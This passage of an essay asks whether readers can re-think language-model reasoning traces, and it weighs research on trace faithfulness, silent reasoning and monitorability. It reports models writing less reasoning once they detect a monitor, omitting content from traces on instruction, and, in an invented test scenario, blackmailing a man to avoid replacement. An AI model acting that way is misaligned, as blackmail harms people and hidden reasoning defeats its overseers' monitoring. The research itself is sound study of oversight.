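P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

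This condition does not require A to make sense to people. Hackers already know strings of gibberish that get a model to break its rules when added to a prompt. Training may simply teach a model to write additions that work. The position paper "Stop anthropomorphizing intermediate tokens as reasoning/thinking traces!" (2026), by several of the same researchers, develops this argument. *Beyond Semantics* advises people in safety-critical fields to have someone check the model's solutions independently rather than depend on its traces.

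Højer objects to the word "reasoning" on other grounds. He says researchers came to use it for a model's output because of the output's format, without asking whether a logical process had produced it. He prefers "inference", which in statistics means generalising from a sample and in machine learning usually just means prediction. That would remove some of the psychological associations. But philosophers such as Boghossian use "inference" for exactly what is in dispute, so the change might only transfer the confusion to a new word.

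The maze results may not apply to large language models, because they come from small models trained only on mazes, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens. A large language model has learned from people's writing, in which what follows "so" usually depends on what came before it, and it would be surprising if it had learned to write such passages without learning to use them at all. Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3 8B, a model that had already learned ordinary language, and report largely similar results, though they warn that its unknown earlier training makes these hard to interpret. Qwen3 8B is also fairly small by the standards of late 2026.

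The models' training is perhaps a bigger issue than their size. In all of these experiments, the researchers trained the models on irrelevant traces. They showed that a model can learn to benefit from text that has nothing to do with its problem, but it doesn't follow that a model trained differently gets nothing from the meaning of its own text.

Valmeekam and colleagues mostly accept this. They claim only that traces need not have a meaning people can interpret. They add that where a trace does make sense, this may be a "fortuitous coincidence" that comes from the rationales in the training data. That seems too strong for a case like the dragon problem, where the answer changed by exactly the amount subtracted in the trace. But the experiments do show that readers can't infer, as they naturally might, that a trace means something to the model because the model does better with it.

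### "Disclaimer illusions"

A trace can also drift away from ordinary language. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, spends much of his time reading the traces of leading models, which few people outside the companies can see. The Chinese article *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) reports what he told a podcast. As training went on, a handful of words, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions", "disclaim" and "marinade", became far more common in the traces than they are in English. Schoen estimates that these words mean roughly what they normally do about a third of the time and are too vague to interpret the rest of the time. In one trace, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appears in the middle of a mathematics problem, and then the mathematics continues.

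Schoen could work out some of the vocabulary. "Craft" often seems to mark the point where the model moves from its working to the answer it will show the user, as in "let's craft message to final". "Myself", with a capital, refers to the running copy of the model. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game where two players can each cooperate or betray the other, a model reasoned that Myself could betray its partner because it would collect the reward and then disappear. A reader who knows what "Myself" means can re-think this reasoning without much trouble.

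This is partly like the problem of reading an undeciphered script. For half a century, scholars could not read clay tablets from Crete written in a script called Linear B. In 1952 Michael Ventris worked out that the language was an early form of Greek, and historians could then learn that the palace clerks had mostly been keeping lists. Even before the script was deciphered, scholars could be confident that the clerks had meant something by what they wrote, but nobody can assume that a model meant anything by "disclaimer illusions".

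Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training pushes the text of a trace towards standard English, and that models have plenty of room to develop a shorthand, much as people do when they write notes on their phones. A shorthand has a meaning, so someone might decipher it. But reinforcement learning also strengthens words that contribute nothing to the reasoning, so a word could become common just because it happened to occur in attempts that scored well. Such a word would look like shorthand to someone who could only count how often it occurred.

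To tell them apart, one would have to find out whether the odd passages help the model reach its answers, for example by removing them and seeing whether the answers get worse. Schoen's estimates don't bear on this, because they concern what the words mean to a reader. R1's performance fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language, which is weak evidence that mixing English and Chinese had been helping. But the additional reward may instead have competed with the reward for right answers.

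Asking the model doesn't help. According to Techno 之王, if you ask it in conversation why it keeps writing "illusions", it answers that it never used the word. Ventris couldn't ask the clerks who wrote his tablets either, but he could compare the tablets with other Greek. A reader has no related language to compare with a model's private vocabulary, except perhaps in the traces of models with similar training.

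A trace in perfect English may be just as impossible for some readers to re-think. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers define legibility inconsistently. Some test whether a weak checker can use the text to catch a bad answer, some have an AI judge estimate whether a person could follow it, and others ask people directly. A trace in which each line fits the next could satisfy the AI judge and still skip a step that only a strong model can fill in. The reader then lacks preparation, which Collingwood thought a historian could often remedy by training herself. A graduate student stuck on such a step today may find it easy in three years. If no human could ever fill it in, none of us could re-think the trace, but that would be hard to establish, since mathematicians needed only weeks to make sense of the "alien craziness" in the Unique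 Games proof.

### Forty minutes of work with nothing on the page

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people keep track of models are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some are weakening faster than they expected. One of these properties is that models have needed to write in order to solve hard problems.

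The institute gave models mathematics problems and had them answer without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes. Safety researchers had already said in September that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

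The change seems to follow from making models better at predicting text. The usual measure of how well they do this is perplexity. If a model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next in some text, its perplexity is

exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_N) / N).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens each time. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after their first stage of training reason better without writing out their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence of this link and urges all leading companies to publish their figures.

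The link may exist because people leave steps out when they write. A textbook may give "it follows that x = 7" without the algebra, so a model can predict the 7 only by somehow doing the algebra without writing it out. As a model gets better at predicting such passages, it gets better at working silently. Wang, Low and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture also improve silent working. One is looping, which means running the same layers several times for each token. This lets the model take more steps between one token and the next, and draganover mentions reports that Astra works this way.

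A model that can solve a problem silently won't necessarily do so when it is free to write, and Wang, Low and colleagues call their measures imperfect for this sort of reason. But models are getting better at choosing what to write. In March 2026 OpenAI found that models mostly failed to follow instructions about the contents of their traces, often remarking in the trace that they were failing and then failing again. By December, 凤凰网 reports, recent models in the institute's tests were better than earlier ones at omitting what researchers told them to omit, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models in these tests had explicit instructions, and the institute gives no figures for how often anything similar happens in ordinary use.

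It isn't clear what gives a model this control. In March, OpenAI found that larger models had more control, but that it fell quickly with further training after the first stage. In November, Wang, Low and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase it, as can training on text that other models wrote. The two findings may concern different kinds of training.

凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was watching. Historians of modern government have a similar difficulty with officials who expect an inquiry and so telephone instead of writing. These officials still have reasons, but the evidence of them is missing. It is also missing for those early Roman emperors who, Collingwood says, doubtless had policies that historians can't discover, though a newly found archive could change that.

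In one respect a model's reasoning is easier to study than the emperors', because developers can record every activation while the model works. Anthropic's researchers used such recordings to find the unwritten method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59, and anyone can now follow the step that combines the method's two results. Activations belong to the outside of the event, but so did Richard Roe's footprints, and the inspector could still reason from them. More study can therefore sometimes make unwritten reasoning readable, though two-digit addition is much simpler than a competition problem.

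### What may be in the activations

Wenshuo Wang recommends that researchers start from the activations anyway. He sets out three hypotheses about what chiefly carries a model's reasoning: the meaning of the written text, the sequence of internal states the model passes through, or the amount of computation, whatever form it takes. He separates them because most experiments change all three at once. If you ask a model to reason in writing, it produces meaningful text, passes through different internal states and computes for longer, so a better answer supports all three hypotheses equally.

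He thinks the best evidence for the written text comes from systems in which a separate program works out the answer from the model's written steps, so the steps must affect the answer. The results with filler tokens favour the amount of computation. For internal states, he cites experiments in which researchers could tell from the activations whether an answer would be right before the relevant reasoning appeared in the text, and others in which steering a few features improved a model's accuracy without written reasoning. He concludes that internal states are the best default assumption, but says this may be wrong for particular tasks and that many of the experiments didn't hold the amount of computation equal.

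This seems a reasonable default for researchers, but text and activations differ less sharply than the title of Wang's paper suggests, since the text feeds back into the activations. If someone does long division with pencil and paper, it would be odd to insist that the reasoning is all in her head or all on the paper. The nature of the unwritten part matters more to a reader who wants to re-think a model's reasoning, and Wang allows that the internal states may not be fully expressible in words.

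Collingwood thought nobody could revive a habit of perception at will. You can recognise a friend across the street by her walk without knowing how you do it. A scientist might one day describe the whole process, neuron by neuron, and you would learn a great deal. You still couldn't re-think it, because you never weighed one consideration against another. If a model's silent steps are like this, better tools will give us a better causal explanation but no reasoning to re-enact. Haiku's estimate that the sum was somewhere near 92 may be an example, since it looks more like an impression than a conclusion.

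But reasoning that nobody writes down can still be deliberate, unlike perception. People do mental arithmetic on purpose and know when they have lost their place. The same skill can also move from one kind to the other, as when a chess player who once had to work out that a sacrifice was sound comes to see it at a glance. The institute's result, that a model gets the right answer to a 40-minute problem, is consistent with either kind. If researchers looking at the activations found that the model had switched approaches because of a difficulty it had run into, that would be some evidence of deliberate reasoning. A reader could then ask whether the difficulty was a good reason to switch, as she would with an emperor's abandoned plan. If they found only many small associations that together favoured the right answer, she would have no decision to re-think, even with a complete description of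 them.

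## Checking a re-thinking against the model

A reader who can follow a trace from beginning to end has found one way the model could have reached its answer. Inspector Jenkins had got about as far before he searched the rectory dustbin. He could only look for clues that already existed, but someone with access to a model can change a sentence or a number, let the model continue, and see the result. Researchers have used such changes to test how well people understand the traces they read.

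### Fifty questions about school arithmetic

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences of a trace influenced which later ones. They collected 30 traces by having two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school arithmetic problems each. The models got every problem right, and any educated adult could do the same, so no reader would fail the test for lack of mathematics.

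They defined influence by deletion. Write q for the question, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ for the sentences so far, and M for the next sentence the model writes. An earlier sentence s꜀ influences the sentence sₜ if

M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) and M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ with s꜀ left out)

differ in meaning. The program always picked the likeliest token, so a difference couldn't be due to chance. Another model rated how similar the two sentences were on a ten-point scale, and the researchers used only clear cases. A rating of 2 or less counted as a change, and 8 or more as no change.

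In each question, participants saw the problem and the trace up to a target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Deleting only one of the four would change the target, and participants had to pick which one. As a hint, they saw the beginning of what the model writes after the deletion. Eighty people each answered 50 questions. All had a degree and English as their first language, and those who did well earned a bonus.

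On average they got 29% right, where guessing would give 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. A scientific background made no significant difference, nor did experience with AI or spending longer on a question. Majorities did somewhat better, but not well. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, and that answer was right 40% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 42%, but its introduction and results section give 40%. With 25 questions, 42% isn't possible, because 10 right answers make 40% and 11 make 44%.)

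### James's sprints

In one of the problems, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each of 60 metres, and the question is how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four marked sentences before it are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including that each sprint is 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
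- D: a proposal to start by understanding the components

The right answer is C, although B is the obvious choice because it is the only option that gives the length of a sprint. Without C, the model's next sentence begins "So first, maybe I should find". The model still writes that each sprint is 60 metres without B, presumably because the question, which is still there, also gives the length.

C is no reason to believe that each sprint is 60 metres. If someone asked the model how it knew the length, it could cite B. C is at most a reason for stating the facts one at a time before calculating, and D gives nearly the same reason. But C is a cause of the target sentence in Collingwood's sense of a handle, because someone who wants the model to write a different sentence can get one by removing C. The deletion test measures handles, and even in a trace this simple, these may not be the reasons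 that a reader re-thinking it is looking for.

Levy and colleagues didn't trick anyone about this. Their instructions told participants to choose the sentence whose absence would change the target. The participants seem to have used reasons as a guide to what deletion would do, and it was a bad guide. On the traces from R1 they scored 37.8%, but on those from Qwen3-32B they scored 20.9%, which is worse than guessing. People with no idea of the answer should get about a quarter right, so something was probably drawing them towards the wrong sentences. The paper prints several questions on which most participants agreed, and these suggest what it was:

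| Problem | Target sentence | Most common choice | Deletion that changed the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted glasses | "Wait, is that right?" | 60% of $5 is $3 | "Okay, let's see." |
| An interrupted download | Does Carla lose her progress? | The download has to start again from the beginning | A proposal to break the problem into parts |
| Sheep in three cities | Charleston has 4 × 20 sheep | Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle | Seattle has 20 sheep |
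| A dance class | 16 divided by 4 is 4 | A proposal to calculate 25% of 16 | The same sentence |

"Okay, let's see" is not a reason to doubt that the glasses cost $64, yet when the researchers deleted it from the start of the trace, R1 stated its total without expressing doubt. In the sheep problem, both sentences are reasons for the multiplication, and it needs both. The participants chose the one that the trace repeats just before the target, so deleting its first appearance made no difference. Similarly, if two friends each remind you about a meeting, you would still have gone if only one had reminded you, but it would be odd to say that neither reminder had anything to do with your going.

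In the dance class, the reason is also the handle, and most participants got it right. Even there, the change is smaller than it sounds, because without the proposal the model begins to multiply 16 by 0.25, which is another way of doing the same sum. The test records only whether the next sentence changed, not whether the answer did, and the new sentence about James could easily be the start of another way to reach 540.

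### The case for the deletion test

Levy and colleagues have a good reply. If a reader is wrong about which sentences led to which, she may also be wrong about anything she infers from those links, including the model's strategy and what information it treated as relevant. A reader who can't tell what the model depended on can't say how it reached its conclusion, even if she has an excellent argument for 540.

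This is right about anyone who offers a re-thinking as an explanation of the model's answer. If the length of a sprint was among the model's reasons, something should change when the model no longer has that information. But deleting B removes only one mention of the length, and an experimenter would also have to change the question to remove the reason itself. So a deletion counts against a re-thinking only if it removes everything that supplied the reason, and few of these deletions did.

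*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) argues against reading traces as explanations. It describes someone alone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds he forgets everything that has happened since he came in, but first he can add one word to the board. He would write down the results he needed later but not all of his working, and he might use abbreviations that meant something only to him. A visitor who read the board as ordinary prose could easily misunderstand it. The paper argues that a model is in a similar position, so the important question is how the model uses the text.

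They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number is a sum of products of earlier ones, so that

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1.

A program that calculates the numbers one at a time needs the earlier ones to continue. But the list doesn't show how the program gets from one number to the next, and few people would call the list an explanation of the 42. The program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads them. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program would work just as well.

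Someone who only reads the list can't get past this difficulty, but someone who can interfere with the program can test her guess. She could change the 14 to 15 before the program writes the next number. If the program adds up products, it will write 44. If it uses another standard rule, which at this point in the list multiplies the last number by 3, it will write 45. If it has memorised the list, it will write 42. All three programs produce the same list without the change. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) describes a similar test for language models, which adds small random amounts to the numbers in a step and then makes the model answer at once. A step is "decorative" if such changes hardly affect the answer.

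### Running a trace again from the middle

Other researchers have looked at how a sentence affects the final answer, not just the next sentence. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace off just before a given sentence and had the model finish it 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in. From the first group, they kept only the runs in which the model had written something with a different meaning in that place. If p(a) is the share of those runs that end in answer a, and q(a) is the share when the sentence is present, the sentence's importance is

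Σ p(a) log(p(a) / q(a)),

added up over all the answers. This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If a sentence raises the chance of the right answer from 30% to 60%, and there is only one wrong answer, its importance is about 0.18.

They applied this to 20 traces, averaging 144 sentences each, by a small model related to DeepSeek-R1, on mathematics problems that the model solves between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt mattered more than those that recalled a fact or did a calculation. When the researchers instead forced the model to answer after each sentence, calculations seemed to matter most. Calculations probably mattered less in the first test because a model usually carries out a calculation once it has decided to, so most of the effect comes from the decision.

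In one problem, the model has to find how many digits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while the other four 6s need four each. The model starts with the tempting argument that all five need four, which makes 20. At sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal, and its chance of getting the right answer rises sharply. It gets 419,430, works out that this needs 19 binary digits, notices the conflict with 20, and checks its arithmetic. It doesn't explain the mistake until sentence 66, where it writes that leading zeros don't count.

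A historian would look for this sort of turning point, and a reader could find it by asking what each part of the trace is for. The reader would also notice that the model changed course more than 50 sentences before it wrote down what was wrong with its first answer. Forcing the model to answer early does not reveal the importance of sentence 13.

A model may also restate a deleted idea a few lines later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace. In their invented scenario, a model that is about to be replaced can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. Some of the traces contain sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which most readers would take as the motive. These sentences were the easiest kind to remove, and removing them changed the outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003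 on the same measure. (Moving a 50% chance to 54% gives about 0.003.) Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Macar and colleagues suggest that the talk of survival is more a rationalisation than a cause.

They may be right, but the experiment has the same gap as the deletion of B. The model could still read in the scenario that it was about to be replaced, so removing the sentence did not remove the motive. A better test of the motive would be to change the scenario so that nothing threatens the model and see whether it still blackmails Kyle.

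### Comparing many traces

Macar and colleagues argue that one trace is never enough, because a model can write many different traces for the same prompt. They asked the small model Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, varying the name on the CV to suggest a black or white man or woman. For each version they collected 500 traces and grouped sentences that made similar points. Calling the candidate overqualified, for example, pushed the model strongly towards a rejection. The name affected how often the model raised particular points, which helps to explain why some names did better than others. A reader might find a fair assessment in any one trace, and would see the name's effect only by comparing many of them.

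The same researchers found that an unmentioned hint works in much this way. Like Zaman and Srivastava, they moved traces written with the professor hint to the question without it, but in longer and longer portions. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence where a reader could say the hint changed the answer. With the hint, the model also wrote "wait" 30% less often.

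Text alone can also be a poor guide to which steps matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a geometry problem in which the model twice checks for a mistake. The first check, on whether the problem was set up wrongly, makes no difference to the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, on whether point A was misplaced, finds a sign error, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues say the two steps look equally important on the page. That may be true for someone skimming, but a reader who worked out the coordinates herself would find the sign error and could see why the second check mattered.

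Still, models that read traces do badly at this too. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could identify which steps a model could do without and still get the right answer. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, while probes on the model's activations were right at least 80% of the time. When the researchers tried to cut traces down to the steps the model needed, following Gemini's ranking left more steps than removing them in random order. The labels for the probes came from a method that itself uses the model's internals, which may have favoured the probes, though the researchers report a check on this.

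Du and colleagues also found that traces for easy problems are less likely to contain an important step, and school arithmetic was among the easiest sets they used. So the sprint trace may have no sentence that matters to its answer, 540, however much its sentences affect one another.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

A reader who understands why a model gave an answer should be able to say, at least roughly, what it would answer if the facts were different. Making this prediction is a better test of re-thinking than the deletion test, because she can work out the new answer from the reasons.

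Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such a test with models as the readers. They asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and had each one explain its answer. Then they changed up to two facts about the patient, and five other models predicted the new answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

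(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, which is roughly 35% of the possible improvement. The 18 models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%.

So explanations help, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on which model wrote them. When the researchers substituted an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and about nine-tenths of the benefit remained. A human reader who thought up her own good reasons for the answer might do nearly as well, without learning anything about the model from its text.

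Most of these explanations were written for the user. The researchers could also test the reasoning traces of the Qwen models, which helped the predictors less. The traces were more than five times as long, so the predictors may have had trouble finding the relevant part.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". Anyone who re-thinks that reasoning will predict that the car still goes straight on if the men and women change places, but GPT-5.2 swerved when they did. The first answer gave a reader no reason to suspect that the pedestrians' sex mattered, and she learned that it did only because somebody swapped the two groups.

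People gain less from explanations than models do, at least in the one small study that compares them. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions after seeing its answer to a related one. With an explanation, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 is an old model, and a two-point difference over 700 questions could easily be chance, but the rise in confidence is far out of proportion to the rise in accuracy.

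The participants also wrote down how they made each prediction. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. One noted that the explanation mentioned free school lunches for eligible children, and inferred that the model's answer would be that few American students are guaranteed lunch. They did badly when the explanation was persuasive but didn't settle the new case. One reasoned that since the explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would classify police officers as in danger, and dropped a correct prediction. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch among 50 participants, who preferred one way of presenting the reasoning but were better at finding errors with simpler traces.

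Developers could also train models to write more useful traces. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded traces that let another model predict the answers to altered questions. This raised accuracy by 35 points when the task was to detect a hint's influence, but by only 2 points on more general changes to the question. The benefit also did not extend to hints against an answer. The training seems mainly to have taught the models to report a particular kind of influence.

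### A procedure for the sprint problem

These experiments suggest a way to check a re-thinking that uses the reader's reasons without assuming they are right. Suppose that, after the lines about James quoted above, the trace multiplies 3 by 3 to get 9 sprints and 9 by 60 to get 540 metres. A reader could then go through six steps.

1. **Identify the problem.** The question asks for the distance in a week, and it assumes that every session is the same. She could work out the number of sprints first, or the distance in one session (180 metres) and multiply that by 3.
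2. **Re-think the steps.** She does the sums herself and sees why each one is needed. Nine is the number of sprints in a week, and each sprint adds 60 metres.
3. **Mark where the reasons give out.** "Let me break this down" gives her nothing to re-think, and she should leave it that way instead of inventing a purpose for it. A less obvious gap is that both of the small numbers are 3, so the trace would look the same if the model had used one of them twice. The problem also comes from a public collection, so the model may simply have remembered 540.
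4. **Predict what a changed premise would do.** If James runs 4 sprints in each session, her account predicts 4 × 3 × 60 = 720. She writes this down before she runs anything, along with what the rival accounts predict. Remembering gives 540, and using the number of sprints twice gives 4 × 4 × 60 = 960.
5. **Run the change.** She asks the new question many times, since a model may not answer in the same way every time.
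6. **Revise.** If the prediction fails, she looks for an account that fits both questions and tests it on a third.

The results of step 5 would mean different things:

| What the model does | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Writes out 4 × 3 × 60 and answers 720 | The answer depends on the number of sprints, as she thought. This is only weak evidence that the model used the written steps, because every correct method gives 720. |
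| Answers 540 | The model ignored the new number. It may have remembered the old answer or used the number of sessions twice. |
| Answers 960 | The model used the number of sprints twice, and the original problem hid the mistake. |
| Writes steps that lead to 720 but answers something else | The written steps didn't determine the answer, so following them doesn't explain it. |
| Answers 720 in some runs and 540 in others | The model has more than one way of answering, and the trace she read shows at most one of them. |

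If the answer is 540, she can tell which explanation is right by also making each sprint 70 metres. A model repeating a memorised answer will still give 540, but one that uses the number of sessions twice will give 3 × 3 × 70 = 630.

If it is 720, she can test the written steps by keeping the question the same and changing the trace. She replaces "9 sprints" with "10 sprints" and lets the model continue. An answer of 600 would show that the model used that line. An answer of 540 could mean either that the model didn't use the line or that it compared the line with the question and corrected it, in which case there might be a "wait" at that point. Macar and colleagues found that models often ignore or soon overwrite sentences inserted by hand, and that such sentences have less effect than ones the model writes itself. So 600 would be stronger evidence that the model used the line than 540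 would be that it didn't. She needs the raw trace to make this second change, but anyone can change the question.

She should also try a change that is irrelevant on her account, such as giving James another name or deleting "let me break this down step by step". The next sentence may well be different, but she should still expect the answer to be 540. If deleting the phrase changed the answer, then the answer would depend on something that isn't among the reasons in the trace, and her account would be incomplete even though its arithmetic is right.

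The sprint problem is an easy case because the answer she expects from the model is also the right one. She can learn more from the procedure when a sensible person could answer either way, as with GPT-5.2's choice between the men and the women, because it is then harder to predict the model's answer just by being good at the subject.

Revising needs care, because it is easy to invent an account that fits the failure. Suppose the model answers 240 for the 4 sprints. She might decide that it treated the question as being about a single session, since 4 × 60 = 240. That makes the answer reasonable, but only because she worked back from the answer to the question, as one could with the botched proof about triangles. Her new account also predicts that changing the number of sessions won't change the answer, so she should change the 3 sessions to 6 and ask again. If the model still answers 240,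 she has some evidence for this account, and if it answers 480, she needs another.
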